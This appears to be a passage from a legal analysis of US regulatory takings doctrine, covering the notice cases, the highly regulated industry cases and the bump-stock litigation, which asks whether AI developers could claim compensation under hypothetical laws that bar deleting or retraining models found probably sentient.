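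Both sides have called the case a victory. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules government cannot put an expiration date on property rights* says the 2001 decision stops regulators from defeating claims by letting time pass. The Rhode Island Coastal Resources Management Council's *CRMC hails RI Court decision on Westerly property owner as win* (2005) celebrates the end of a 19-year dispute in which the state paid nothing. Echeverria had predicted that result within weeks of the Supreme Court's decision. Even when notice doesn't bar a claim, the owner must still prove a loss, which Palazzolo failed to do.

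### Tahoe-Sierra, Murr and Guggenheim

O'Connor's approach gained a majority the next year. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. Owners of vacant lots argued that a complete ban was a total taking for as long as it lasted. The Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three and held that the Penn Central test should apply. Stevens's opinion, which Kennedy joined, quoted O'Connor's warning in *Palazzolo* against adopting fixed rules "in either direction".

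The trial court in that case had found that people around Lake Tahoe waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, so they could not reasonably have expected to build within the few years at issue. AI developers would have a much better argument about delay, because a 32-month pause could last longer than a model stays on the market.

Stevens also defended temporary bans because they stop owners from rushing to build before a plan is ready. A short freeze on deleting AI models while a legislature considers a permanent ban might prevent a similar rush, and *Tahoe-Sierra* suggests the freeze would not automatically be a taking.

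*Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) involved something closer to a conditional rule. The Murrs' parents bought two neighboring lots on the St. Croix River in the 1960s and held one in their own names and the other in the name of the family's plumbing company. Under rules that took effect in 1976, anyone who owned two small adjacent lots could not sell or develop them separately. The rules did not affect the family until 1995, when the children became the owners of both lots. About ten years later, the children wanted to sell one lot and learned that they could not.

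The Supreme Court ruled against the Murrs by five votes to three. Kennedy repeated that a valid claim does not disappear because someone acquired the property after the law passed. But he added that most owners would consider a reasonable restriction already in place when forming their expectations. He said the same about a restriction that takes effect only after, or because of, a change in ownership. The two lots together were worth $698,300 under the rules and would have been worth $771,000 if the family could have built on them separately, so the loss was less than 10%.

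Murr helps support conditional AI welfare rules, because the Court counted a restriction that had been dormant for almost twenty years. But the comparison is limited, because the Murrs' own actions triggered the restriction, and anyone who read the rule could have predicted the result. An AI developer can't control whether a scientific panel finds that its models are probably sentient, and may have no good way to estimate the odds.

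*Murr* also affects how courts measure the loss. Kennedy asked whether an owner would reasonably expect a court to consider the two lots together. He treated them as one property after considering how state law treated them, what the land was like and how each lot affected the other's value. A court might likewise combine several versions of an AI model that share data and customers, which would make the loss of any one version look smaller.

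Notice had its greatest effect in *Guggenheim v. City of Goleta* (2010), a Ninth Circuit case about a mobile home park near Santa Barbara, California. The county had controlled rents there since 1979. Daniel Guggenheim and his co-owners bought the park in 1997 and sued when the new city of Goleta adopted the county's ordinance in 2002. They had evidence that the ordinance kept rents far below the market rate. An eleven-judge panel ruled for the city, with three judges dissenting.

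Judge Andrew Kleinfeld wrote for the majority that the price the owners paid had presumably reflected the rent control. They could not reasonably have expected to charge more, and had only a "starry eyed hope of winning the jackpot" if the law changed. He pointed out that many tenants had bought their mobile homes after rent control began, at prices that reflected the low rents, so ending rent control would have given the park's owners a windfall at the tenants' expense.

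The dissenters thought the decision brought back the bar that *Palazzolo* had rejected. The majority answered that the Guggenheims had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as written and can be brought before an agency applies it. Kennedy had worried about owners who lost the land before their claims were ready, and that concern is weaker when an earlier owner could have sued at once. In the Ninth Circuit, buying after the rule was passed therefore hurts a facial challenge more than a challenge to how the rule was applied. The Federal Circuit also treats notice as relevant after *Palazzolo*, particularly in regulated industries.

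*Guggenheim* is stronger evidence that notice weakens takings claims than *Palazzolo*'s loss on remand, because the owners had a serious economic loss and their claim failed largely because the law was already in place when they bought. But they had probably paid a price that reflected the restriction, and the seller had borne the original loss. Palazzolo received the marsh in 1978 from his own company, which had paid for it before the rules existed.

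### The Penn Central test in 2026

The Supreme Court does not appear to have changed either the Penn Central test or the role of notice in 2025 or 2026. Its main takings decision of the past year instead allowed local governments to pay far less than market value for homes they seize over unpaid taxes, a ruling Somin (2026) criticizes in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*. *Hoffman v. WBI Energy Transmission*, which the Court heard in November, concerns payment for land used by a gas pipeline. Reason's *Supreme Court seems skeptical of property owners in natural gas pipeline case* (2026) expected the landowners to lose.

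The Court has also turned down chances to reconsider regulatory takings. In March 2026 it refused to hear a dispute over whether the loss of water rights is a physical or a regulatory taking. WLF had urged the justices to use the case to overhaul the doctrine, as described in its *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026). In June the Court declined to hear a Florida Keys zoning case, leaving in place a ruling in the landowners' favor, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case*. Justice Clarence Thomas, however, repeated his call in 2021 for "a fresh look" at whether regulatory takings law fits the original meaning of the Constitution.

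The ripeness requirement is more likely to change soon. The Court has agreed to decide whether people must get a final decision from local officials, as Palazzolo had to, before bringing religious freedom claims. Inverse Condemnation's *SCOTUS will answer whether Williamson County final decision ripeness governs free exercise* (2026) warns that the justices could exempt religious claims and leave the requirement more firmly in place for takings. Inverse Condemnation's *New cert petition* (2026) reports on a New York landlord who asked the Court in June to stop judges from dismissing takings claims as premature when applying for relief would be pointless. If that argument succeeds, owners of AI systems could sue sooner, perhaps before a conditional rule's duties begin.

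### Models made after the rule

Palazzolo's marsh existed before the wetland rules, and so did his company's right to use it. An AI model is different because its owner usually creates it. If a legislature passes a welfare rule in 2027 and a developer trains a model in 2029, nobody has ever owned that model free of the rule.

Most of Kennedy's reasons for rejecting the notice bar do not apply to such a model. No earlier owner could lose a claim by dying or selling too soon, no transfer wipes out anyone's rights, and every developer that trains a model after 2027 starts from the same position. Notice therefore helps the government more than it did in *Palazzolo*.

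But O'Connor's windfall argument is weaker here too. The Guggenheims probably paid less for their park because of rent control. The chance that a model will someday have legal protection doesn't lower what its developer pays for chips or engineers, so any later compensation would repay money the developer had spent. The government would have to rely on the simpler argument that the developer knew the risk and went ahead, as Monsanto did when it submitted data after 1978.

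That argument also has limits. The raisin growers in *Horne* grew each year's crop long after the government created its program in 1949, and they still won. *Horne* involved a physical appropriation, so it does not settle what would happen under the Penn Central test, but it does show that a government cannot escape the Takings Clause simply by passing a law before the property exists. Kennedy's concern about extreme laws also remains, because if notice alone defeated takings claims, a legislature could claim sweeping control over everything made in the future.

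*Palazzolo* applies more directly when models change owners, such as when one AI company buys another or moves its models to a new corporation in a reorganization. If the models are older than the welfare rule, the new owner should not lose the takings claim merely because of the transfer. A company that bought the models cheaply because of the rule would have a weaker case than one that received them from its own subsidiary.

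The hardest cases may involve models that developers build from earlier ones. A company might train a base model before the statute, then spend years improving it. The government would argue that each new version is a new investment made with notice of the statute. The developer could reply that Gale looked back to Palazzolo's first investment in 1959, although Palazzolo did not hold the title until 1978. On that approach, a court should ask what the company expected when it began building the data and methods that all the versions share. Early notice would then weaken the developer's claims more slowly than the models' release dates suggest.

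## Coal leases and subsidized housing: when a regulated industry should expect more rules

In takings law, a highly regulated industry is one with so many rules that courts expect business owners to anticipate more. Monsanto lost its claim over the oldest pesticide data partly for this reason, although no statute had given it notice. If courts took the same view of AI, a government could defeat many claims without having announced anything. Otherwise, it would have to rely more on an early statute.

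The Federal Circuit has developed this idea in cases about uranium, coal and low-income housing. An AI developer seeking compensation for an act of Congress would probably end up in that court. The uranium and coal companies lost, but the housing developers won, at least at first, even though the government controlled almost every part of their business.

### The uranium cleanup and its three questions

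Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois power company, signed its first long-term contracts in 1969 for the government to enrich uranium for its reactors. The government's plants had made material for nuclear weapons for decades and were badly contaminated. In 1992 Congress ordered power companies to pay up to about a third of the cleanup cost, divided according to how much of the plants' enriched uranium each had bought. Edison had paid about $95.5 million by the time it argued in court that Congress was charging it again for services it had already bought.

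In the Federal Circuit's *Commonwealth Edison Company v. United States* (2001), eight of eleven judges ruled against the company. Judge Timothy Dyk first held that a duty to pay money is not a taking, because it does not affect any particular piece of property. He then asked whether the charge violated the Due Process Clause, which forbids arbitrary laws. That depended partly on what a reasonable company in Edison's position should have expected, and Dyk drew three questions from earlier cases:

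1. Was the company operating in a highly regulated industry?
2. Did it know of the problem behind the rule when it acted?
3. Given the regulation in force at the time, could it reasonably have anticipated the possibility of the new rule?

Edison did badly on all of them. Nobody disputed that nuclear power is highly regulated, and Edison's complaint acknowledged that the whole industry understood the need to decontaminate nuclear facilities. To assess what Edison could have anticipated, Dyk reviewed the law in force when it sent in its uranium. From 1980, a federal statute made companies pay to clean up hazardous waste, even if they had hired someone else to handle it. Earlier law included federal pollution statutes and the old common-law rules on nuisance and dangerous activities.

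Edison replied that none of this law would have made it pay for plants that the government had already contaminated. Dyk thought the relevant question was instead "whether extension of existing law could be foreseen as reasonably possible". The extension did not have to be certain or small.

This is a low standard, but it depends on having some existing law to extend. Edison had to foresee one more charge in a legal system that already charged polluters in many ways. No such system exists for AI welfare. Without an earlier statute, a government would have to argue that a duty to a computer program is a foreseeable extension of the duties people owe to animals. A conditional rule would make the government's argument much stronger, since the owner would only have to foresee that someone might make the finding described in the statute.

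Edison also claimed that officials had led it to believe the contract price covered the cleanup. Dyk gave this no weight. The officials had not promised that Congress would leave the industry alone, and they had no authority to promise that. The contracts contained no such promise either, and courts will not read a contract as limiting Congress's power unless the promise is unmistakable. So if an official assures an AI company that nobody plans to protect its models, the assurance probably doesn't create an expectation that a court would enforce.

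The question about knowledge could also count against AI developers. A company that has published research on whether its models can suffer can hardly claim it was unaware of the issue. But everyone agreed that uranium was hazardous, whereas a developer may know only that people disagree about AI sentience. Dyk did not say how much a company must know, or whether a favorable answer to just one of the questions would be enough for the government to win.

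Under his ruling on money, the Takings Clause would probably not apply if Congress charged developers a fee to pay for welfare research, whatever notice they had received. An order to keep a model running would also cost money, but it would control how the owner uses a specific piece of property, so a developer could reasonably argue that the ruling does not cover it.

### The pension cases

Dyk took much of his reasoning from two Supreme Court cases about pension plans that several employers fund together. Under a 1974 law, an employer that left such a plan owed money only if the plan failed within five years, and never more than 30% of the employer's net worth. In 1980 Congress made departing employers pay a share of any shortfall in the plan's funds, whether or not the plan later failed.

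In *Connolly* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected a takings claim against the 1980 law partly because legislators had been concerned about pensions since long before 1974, which gave prudent employers "more than sufficient notice" that leaving a plan might cost them more. The Court relied on an older principle that a regulated business cannot object when Congress later strengthens a law to achieve its original aim. The Federal Circuit used the same principle against Edison. In *Concrete Pipe* (1993), an employer that had joined its plan while the 30% limit was in force objected that Congress had changed the terms. The Court answered that the employer had no good reason to expect the limit to last forever.

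Under the 1974 law, an employer owed nothing unless the plan failed. The law still counted as notice of a stricter one that dropped that condition. By the same reasoning, a statute that bans deleting AI models if a panel finds them probably sentient might give notice of a later ban that requires no finding.

However, both pension laws addressed the same problem of employers leaving plans without enough money to pay promised pensions. The cases therefore show that a business should expect Congress to deal more firmly with a problem it has already taken up. They offer much less support for expecting Congress to take up a new problem, so a conditional ban on deletion would be weak notice of a later limit on retraining.

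### Coal leases in Tennessee

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires a permit for surface mining and sets environmental standards for it. Coal operators challenged the Act in court in 1978. The federal Office of Surface Mining enforces it in Tennessee.

Rith Energy bought two coal leases there in 1985 for about $33,500. The leases warned that permits were uncertain. The agency gave Rith a permit in January 1986, relying on soil tests that showed little risk of acid. After receiving complaints, the agency took its own samples and found that mining would probably send acid into an aquifer that supplied local drinking water. It suspended the permit that June and never restored it. Rith had mined only about 14% of the coal it had expected to get under the permit.

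In the Federal Circuit's *Rith Energy, Inc. v. United States* (2001), Judge William Bryson ruled for the government. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act was eight years old when Rith bought the leases, and it specifically required mine operators to avoid acid drainage, so Rith had no reason to expect that it could mine in a way likely to cause that drainage. Rith had also earned a profit of about $500,000 on the coal it extracted.

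*Rith* is relevant to AI because the agency had first approved the mine, then changed its mind only in response to new evidence. A welfare panel might do the same, clearing a model in 2028 and reversing itself in 2030 after better research. *Rith* suggests that the first decision would not protect the developer much if the statute had already made clear what the panel would look for. But Rith's own tests had understated the acid, so a developer that gave the panel accurate information would be a more sympathetic claimant.

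Two months after Bryson's opinion, the Supreme Court decided *Palazzolo*. Rith asked for a rehearing, arguing that a buyer's knowledge of a statute could no longer defeat a claim. The Federal Circuit refused. Bryson agreed that the government can't take whatever it wants "as long as it announces far enough in advance its intention to do so." But he thought *Palazzolo* had rejected only an automatic bar, and that an owner's expectations were still "especially important" in a highly regulated industry. He also thought the footnote in *Nollan*, which gave no weight to an announced policy, concerned physical takings, not limits on use. If he was right, an early announcement could help a government defend limits on what owners do with AI models, but would not help it defend seizing them.

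### Appolo Fuels

The 1977 Act also contains a rule that has no effect until someone invokes it. Anyone who may be harmed by surface mining can petition the agency to declare an area unsuitable for such mining. The agency must hold a public hearing and give written reasons for its decision. One ground for a petition is that mining could substantially reduce the long-term productivity of a water supply. If the agency grants the petition, it can refuse all permits for the area, even to companies that already hold leases there.

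Appolo Fuels, a Kentucky mining company, wanted to mine the land around Fern Lake, which supplied water to the city of Middlesboro.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Congress passes the Act, including the petition process |
| 1989 | Appolo acquires its first large lease near the lake |
| February 1994 | Appolo applies for a permit to mine 214 acres |
| Shortly afterward | Middlesboro and a parks group petition the agency to close 3,780 acres to surface mining |
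| February 1995 | Appolo acquires a second large lease, which states that the pending petition could affect part of the land |
| September 1996 | The agency grants the petition for the whole area |

The agency found that mining would significantly damage the lake's water and that the chemical changes would last several hundred years. Appolo sued for compensation, saying it had lost 78% of the coal in the first lease and 92% in the second.

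In *Appolo Fuels, Inc. v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit assumed that the leases had lost that much of their value and still ruled against the company without a trial. Dyk, who again wrote the opinion, applied the three questions from Edison's case and said that they work equally well for takings claims. He found that the Act alone was enough to show that coal mining is highly regulated. Nothing suggested that Appolo was unaware of the environmental dangers. The company could also have anticipated that the agency would close some or all of the land, because the Act set out a process for doing so.

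Appolo argued that its long experience of mining under the Act had led it to expect that nobody would file a petition and that the agency would reject any that was filed. It wanted a trial on whether this expectation was reasonable. Dyk refused because the law in force when Appolo bought the leases made the answer clear. The closure was "easily foreseen, not necessarily as a certainty, but as a reasonable possibility." He noted that Appolo had found no agency decision suggesting that petitions were unavailable in similar circumstances, so a history of refusals might have helped.

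Appolo also complained that the agency had taken about 18 months longer than the Act allows. Dyk did not consider the delay extraordinary. He added that because the final decision in this case was not a taking, the uncertainty while it was pending could not be one either.

### The closest precedent for a conditional rule

*Appolo Fuels* is the decided case closest to a dispute over a conditional AI welfare rule. The legislature had described a restriction and the finding that would trigger it, and the company invested before anyone had made that finding. Outsiders then asked for the finding, an agency made it on scientific evidence, and the company lost most of the value of its leases. Appolo had no control over the trigger, unlike the owners in *Murr*, who had set off the restriction on their own land.

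The 1989 lease matters most for this comparison. When Appolo acquired it, nobody had filed a petition, and the company's only warning was the general process in the Act. Dyk still treated the two leases alike. An AI developer in the same position would have trained a model after the legislature passed a conditional ban but before anyone asked the panel to examine models of that type.

The decision also helps answer the objection that notice is weak when the rules depend on an uncertain trigger. A developer might argue that it reasonably put the chance of a sentience finding at 5%. Under Dyk's test, the government has to show only that the finding was reasonably possible, not that it was likely. Dyk gave no number, so 5% may not be enough, but a statute that sets up a panel to look for sentience is some evidence that the legislature took the possibility seriously.

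Coal companies, however, deal with the 1977 Act constantly, because they can't mine without a permit. Dyk described it as a comprehensive system that had been in effect since Appolo's early years in the industry. A welfare statute that did nothing until a panel made a finding would not make AI a highly regulated industry in the same way. A statute that required developers to register their models or file reports from the start might come closer.

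The rule's purpose also mattered. Dyk said that Appolo's lack of reasonable expectations, together with the government's aim of protecting health and safety, outweighed even a severe loss. He did not say that notice alone defeated the claim. A ban on deleting models has no similar public health purpose, such as protecting drinking water. The government could answer that mistreating a sentient system is also a harm, and that the owner has no right to cause it. That argument would be stronger for a ban on cruel uses than for a duty to keep a retired model running, which would require the owner to provide a benefit.

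Finally, Appolo had to accept the agency's findings. A company that claims compensation for a taking must assume that the government acted lawfully, so it can't argue in the same lawsuit that the science was wrong. An AI developer that disputed the panel's sentience finding would likewise need to challenge it separately.

The result was different for coal that an owner held before Congress passed the 1977 Act. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Whitney Benefits, Inc. v. United States*, the court found the Act had taken one such deposit because its conditions made a mining permit impossible to obtain. The comparison with Appolo is imperfect, since Whitney lost its whole right to surface mine the deposit as soon as the Act passed, while Appolo kept some coal outside the closed area. But it suggests that the government could rely much less on *Appolo Fuels* against claims over models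 that developers trained before the legislature acted.

### The housing developers' right to leave

In the 1960s Congress began offering private developers cheap mortgages to build low-income housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) insured these forty-year mortgages. In return, HUD controlled the rents, the tenants' incomes and the developers' profits. It also audited and inspected the buildings. After twenty years, however, a developer could pay off the mortgage without HUD's approval and end these controls. This right appeared both in HUD's regulations and in the mortgage notes, which HUD had reviewed.

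As the twenty years neared their end, Congress worried that thousands of tenants would lose affordable homes. Laws passed in 1988 and 1990 stopped developers from simply paying off their mortgages and leaving the program. Congress restored that right in 1996, but by then 42 developers had sued.

In *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit ruled for the four developers whose claims had already gone through a trial. The government had argued that nobody in such a heavily regulated program could reasonably expect the rules to stay the same, especially as HUD had reserved the power to amend its regulations. Judge Paul Michel agreed that regulation reduces what a business can expect, but not that it eliminates every reasonable expectation. The developers should have foreseen changes in the rents they could charge or the tenants they had to accept, since the program existed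 to control those things, but they had no similar reason to expect that Congress would stop them from leaving the program.

Michel relied on several facts:

- The right to leave was a central part of the bargain. The trial court had found that HUD used it to attract developers, and that these four would not have joined without the profits they expected to make afterward.
- No earlier law had limited the right or treated its use as a problem. In *Connolly*, by contrast, the 1974 law had already dealt with the danger that pension plans would run out of money.
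- Congress had previously responded to housing shortages by paying for more housing, and it could have done so again. The developers had no reason to expect a law that would discourage others from joining the program.

The outcome may also have depended on how Michel framed the issue. He asked whether a reasonable developer "would have expected" the government to cancel the right, while Dyk's test is only whether the new law was a reasonable possibility. A careful developer in 1970 might well have thought it possible that Congress would someday interfere with the right to leave, without expecting it to happen. A conditional AI welfare rule depends on a finding that investors may consider unlikely, so the government would want a court to use Dyk's wording rather than Michel's.

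Michel concluded that the laws had cost the four developers about 96% of their possible return. Together they earned $45,741 a year on about $17.5 million of equity in their property, a return of roughly 0.3%. He compared this with the 8.5% they could have earned on low-risk bonds.

He also objected that a few housing developers were bearing the cost of a national housing shortage they had not caused, when Congress could have spread it across all taxpayers. AI developers could make the same complaint about a duty to maintain retired models indefinitely. The complaint would be less convincing against a limit on how they treat the models they use, because they would be responsible for that treatment.

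### How later housing claims failed

The trial court later granted the four developers an award, according to the Federal Circuit's opinion in *Independence Park Apartments v. United States* (2006). Other developers in the same programs did not do as well.

The next group of owners won in the trial court, but a seven-judge Federal Circuit panel set the decision aside in *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2007). Dyk noted that the 2003 ruling rested on a partial record and limited government arguments. He also doubted that the right to leave the program had been so important, since the owners might have joined for the financial benefits alone. They had typically invested cash worth only 1.8% to 3% of a property's value. Their permitted profit could be 25% a year on that cash, and they also received large tax deductions.

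The panel also changed how courts measure the loss. Michel had looked at the developers' annual return while the restriction was in force. Courts now had to compare the loss with the value of the whole property, including the income it would earn after the restriction ended.

The size of an owner's loss can depend heavily on how a court measures it. Suppose a building is worth $10 million and earns $800,000 a year, and a new law cuts that income to $40,000 a year for five years. The owner loses 95% of the income during those years. But if a court discounts the lost income at 8% a year, the loss is worth about $3 million today, or 30% of the building's value.

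In *CCA Associates v. US* (2011), the Federal Circuit reversed a trial court's finding of a taking because an economic impact of 18% was too small. CCA had also failed to show that the right to prepay was its main reason for investing. The Federal Circuit explained that the 2007 decision bound it to use the newer economic analysis.

This method may help the government less in an AI case. An apartment building can recover its value after a five-year restriction, but a leading AI model may be obsolete within two years. A two-year ban on using it could destroy nearly all of its value by either measure. The *Murr* test might allow a court to avoid this conclusion by treating several generations of models as one property.

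The last of the housing cases, *Anaheim Gardens, L.P. v. United States* (2020), allows a clear comparison between owners who had notice and owners who didn't. According to Justia's summary, six owners appealed. Five had owned their buildings before Congress removed the right to prepay, and the appeals court revived their claims. The sixth bought its building in 1991, after the change, and lost because it was a sophisticated investor that knew at the time that it could not prepay. The program and the restriction were the same, so the date of purchase seems to have decided whether the claim survived.

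The court said that it had not applied an automatic bar and that the 1991 buyer lacked enough evidence to win at trial. Inverse Condemnation's *Mi Casa Ain't Su Casa* (2020) criticized this approach as a way to bring back an automatic rule without admitting it. That criticism has some force, since it is hard to imagine what evidence such a buyer could have offered, except perhaps that Congress was already planning to restore the right.

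The other five owners gained little from their victory. Bond Case Briefs' *Gardens v. United States* (2025) reports that the trial judge put their losses at between 5.9% and 27.4% and found no taking. The judge rejected the government's argument that early tax breaks had mattered more to investors than the right to leave, so at least one owner's expectation remained reasonable, but this did not outweigh the modest size of the loss. By then the case was 31 years old, and the Court of Federal Claims' *Anaheim Gardens v. United States* acknowledged that the delay had deprived the parties of important evidence. The owners' main expert had died before the decision.

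### What counts as highly regulated

None of these judges gave a general definition of a highly regulated industry. Michel pointed out that both "highly regulated" and "field" need interpretation. He gave banking as an extreme case, in which the government regulates every part of the business and often changes the rules, but he did not think private mortgage lending was highly regulated. Whether a business counts as highly regulated can therefore depend largely on how broadly a court describes it. A government might say that an AI developer sells software to consumers, which many laws already cover. The developer may reply that its field is training AI models, which has far fewer rules, and fewer still for the models' own benefit.

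The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, has a similar-sounding but much narrower category: "closely regulated" businesses, which inspectors may sometimes enter without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest records to the police on demand. The Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, even though they need licenses and must follow many health and safety rules.

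Takings law has no list of closely regulated industries like the one in *Patel*, a Fourth Amendment case. Courts have used similar reasoning against pension sponsors, pesticide makers and nuclear power companies, none of which are on that list. An AI developer therefore could not defeat the government's argument about expectations merely by pointing out that AI is not on it either. In a search case, the "closely regulated" label can remove the need for a warrant, while in a takings case it usually affects only what an owner could reasonably expect. Winning the argument about expectations would therefore not let the government search a data center without a warrant.

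### Specific rules and contrary promises

The coal companies lost and the first housing developers won mainly because of what each could learn from the existing rules about the specific thing the government later restricted. The amount of regulation does not explain the outcomes, because HUD supervised the apartment buildings at least as closely as the Office of Surface Mining supervised the mines.

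Rith bought its leases under a statute that specifically addressed acid drainage, and Appolo bought under one that let an agency close land to mining. The housing developers, by contrast, had joined a program whose regulations guaranteed that they could leave. Congress's general interest in affordable housing was not notice that it might withdraw this guarantee. The buyer in 1991 bought after Congress had withdrawn it, and so was in much the same position as the coal companies.

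Edison's case fits this pattern less well, because no earlier law clearly addressed its situation. General pollution law was enough to defeat its claim. But Dyk was applying the Due Process Clause, under which courts strike down economic laws only in extreme cases, and Edison could not point to any binding promise. A legislature that wanted to reduce its later liability would be safer passing a specific rule and relying on *Appolo Fuels* than hoping a court would accept vague warnings.

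A resolution declaring that sentient AI systems would deserve protection would therefore do little to weaken later takings claims. The housing developers knew that Congress cared about low-income tenants, and AI developers could likewise accept a general concern for AI welfare and still have no reason to expect a ban on retraining. A statute would be much more like the 1977 Act if it named deletion or retraining, described the finding that would trigger a restriction, and specified who would make it. Such a statute would be most useful against claims over models trained after its enactment.

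A government could still undermine its own notice by promising the opposite. Suppose a state persuades an AI company to build a data center by signing a twenty-year agreement that lets the company delete or modify its models as it sees fit. If the company would have built elsewhere without that term, it could later compare itself to the developers in *Cienega Gardens*. Even if the state had a conditional welfare statute on its books throughout, the company could point to the more specific agreement the state signed.

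## The bump-stock ban: a later classification under an existing prohibition

Appolo Fuels had a property right in its coal, and the Federal Circuit asked how much mining the company could reasonably have expected to do. In a 2021 case about bump stocks, the same court did not reach the question of the owners' expectations. It held that they had no right to keep their bump stocks, because a statute older than the devices already limited what anyone could own.

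### How a lawful accessory became a machine gun

A bump stock replaces the fixed shoulder stock of a semiautomatic rifle with one that slides. The recoil from each shot pushes the rifle back, which lets the trigger reset. If the shooter keeps pressing the rifle forward, the trigger then moves back against the finger and fires again, so the rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun.

Since 1986 federal law has made it a crime to possess or transfer a machine gun, except for guns that people lawfully owned before May 19 of that year. The statute defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) enforces the ban and has changed its interpretation of what the ban covers. In 2002 it decided that the Akins Accelerator, an early bump stock with an internal spring, was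 not a machine gun. It reversed that decision in 2006, and an appeals court upheld the reversal. Between 2008 and 2017, ATF issued ten letters finding that other bump stocks were lawful.

In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to kill 58 people. The Justice Department, which includes ATF, issued a rule in December 2018 that classified bump stocks as machine guns. Owners had to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in by March 26, 2019, without payment. Roy McCutchen and a gun dealer, Paducah Shooter's Supply, sued for compensation on the day the department issued the rule.

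### The limit on title

In the Federal Circuit's *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), Judge Richard Taranto began with what the owners said they had lost, which was the right to go on possessing or selling their bump stocks. He concluded that they had never had that right against a valid application of the machine-gun ban. His argument had three steps:

1. Existing law can limit an owner's title, and the government takes nothing when it enforces such a limit. The Federal Circuit had already held that a federal statute can limit title to property that comes into existence after Congress passes it.
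2. The 1986 ban was older than every bump stock in the case.
3. The 2018 rule only interpreted the ban, and the owners had conceded that the interpretation was valid.

The concession mattered a great deal. If the government's reading was the best one, bump stocks had been illegal from the day they were made. If the statute was ambiguous, courts at that time often let an agency choose between reasonable readings under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision. Taranto thought the owners would lose even then, because Congress had given the agency power to interpret the ban before they bought their bump stocks. In his view, they had no property right in the hope that the agency would choose the reading they preferred.

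The Supreme Court abandoned the *Chevron* doctrine in 2024. An agency applying a federal statute would now usually have to show that its reading is the best one, or that Congress gave it authority to fill in the details.

The owners also relied on ATF's ten letters. Taranto replied that ATF had warned in its public handbook since at least 2007 that classifications were "subject to change if later determined to be erroneous". He reasoned that, at most, the letters gave owners an interest that ATF could end by correcting its mistake. He compared the letters to the licenses in an earlier Supreme Court case, which the government could revoke at any time, so they created no property right that required compensation.

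Taranto limited the holding in two ways. He distinguished the machine-gun ban, which was "very specific" and described how particular devices work, from a law that states a broad goal and lets an agency pursue it. In *Preseault*, a 1996 case about turning a railroad line into a public trail, the Federal Circuit had refused to treat a law of that kind as a limit on title. Taranto also left open what would happen if a court, not just the agency, had wrongly ruled that a device was lawful before the owner bought it.

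### How this differs from an argument about expectations

An argument about expectations affects one Penn Central factor, and a court can still find a taking if the loss is severe enough. A limit on title can end a claim before the court asks whether the government took anything, and for that reason *"Background Principles" and the General Law of Property*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls such limits "strong medicine." The McCutchen plaintiffs lost the whole value of their bump stocks, but the Federal Circuit did not weigh that loss.

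The argument also works against claims that don't depend on the owner's expectations, such as McCutchen's claim that the order to destroy or surrender his bump stocks was a physical appropriation. If he never had a right to keep them, it didn't matter whether the rule regulated or seized them.

In return, the government has to prove that the statute already covered the property, and the bump-stock owners lost because they had conceded a reading under which it did. For Appolo to lose, it was enough that closure of its land was reasonably possible under the statute.

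### Judge Wallach's alternative

Judge Evan Wallach agreed that the owners should lose but rejected the argument about title. He thought it came from *Lucas*, a case about land, and worried that using it here would give owners of dangerous weapons some of the protection that landowners have. He quoted the warning in *Lucas* that new regulation might make personal property worthless.

He would have relied on the police power, the government's general authority to protect the public. Marien traces this idea to nineteenth-century cases such as *Mugler v. Kansas*, in which the Supreme Court let Kansas ban the making and sale of beer without paying a brewer. The Court said that a ban on a use of property is not a taking if valid legislation declares that use harmful to "health, morals, or safety."

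This route would suit an AI welfare rule even better than Taranto's, since it needs no earlier statute and "morals" could cover cruelty to a sentient system. But Taranto explained that the majority avoided it because the Supreme Court has said the police power is as broad as the "public use" for which the government may take property. If every use of that power were exempt from the Takings Clause, it is hard to see what the government would ever have to pay for. Wallach tried to avoid this problem by limiting his argument to dangerous and unusual weapons and the criminal laws against them, a limit that would leave out most AI models.

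### What *Garland v. Cargill* changed

Other owners had challenged the rule itself, and they won in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). The U.S. Supreme Court held that ATF had exceeded its authority because a bump stock does not turn a semiautomatic rifle into a machine gun. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported that the Court split 6–3 along ideological lines.

*Cargill* removed the premise that the classification was valid. It was not a takings case, and it left Taranto's reasoning about title unchanged. A companion lawsuit, *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, had failed along with McCutchen's. In May 2025, after *Cargill*, Judge Loren Smith (2025) allowed the claim to go forward in the Court of Federal Claims.

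The government argued that the rule had "merely clarified" an existing ban. Smith replied that if this were true, nearly everyone who owned a bump stock had been committing a felony for years. ATF had denied that when it issued the rule, writing that the rule "would criminalize only future conduct". Smith accepted the agency's statement and concluded that the rule had created a new obligation. The next month, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas also let a bump-stock claim proceed, in *Lane v. United States*.

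An unlawful rule can be a taking, even though courts usually remedy such a rule by striking it down. Both judges relied on *Darby Development*, a 2024 Federal Circuit decision about the federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under that decision, officials who act within the normal scope of their duties can make the government liable for a taking even if they misread the law.

Slide Fire, which dominated the bump-stock market, says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, so the government could have to pay it roughly $30 million to $102 million. In a later ruling from June, also called *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Smith (2026) allowed the claim for the destroyed bump stocks and another for ten patents that Slide Fire said the rule had made useless. He held that the total-loss rule from *Lucas* can apply to intangible property. If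 other courts agree, AI developers could use that holding to protect the trade secrets in their model weights.

These rulings only let the cases continue. Nobody has yet won compensation, and the Federal Circuit may decide the questions differently. But the government has withdrawn its police-power argument in both the Texas case and the 2025 proceedings before Smith, so Wallach's alternative did not defeat the claims after the classification was invalidated.

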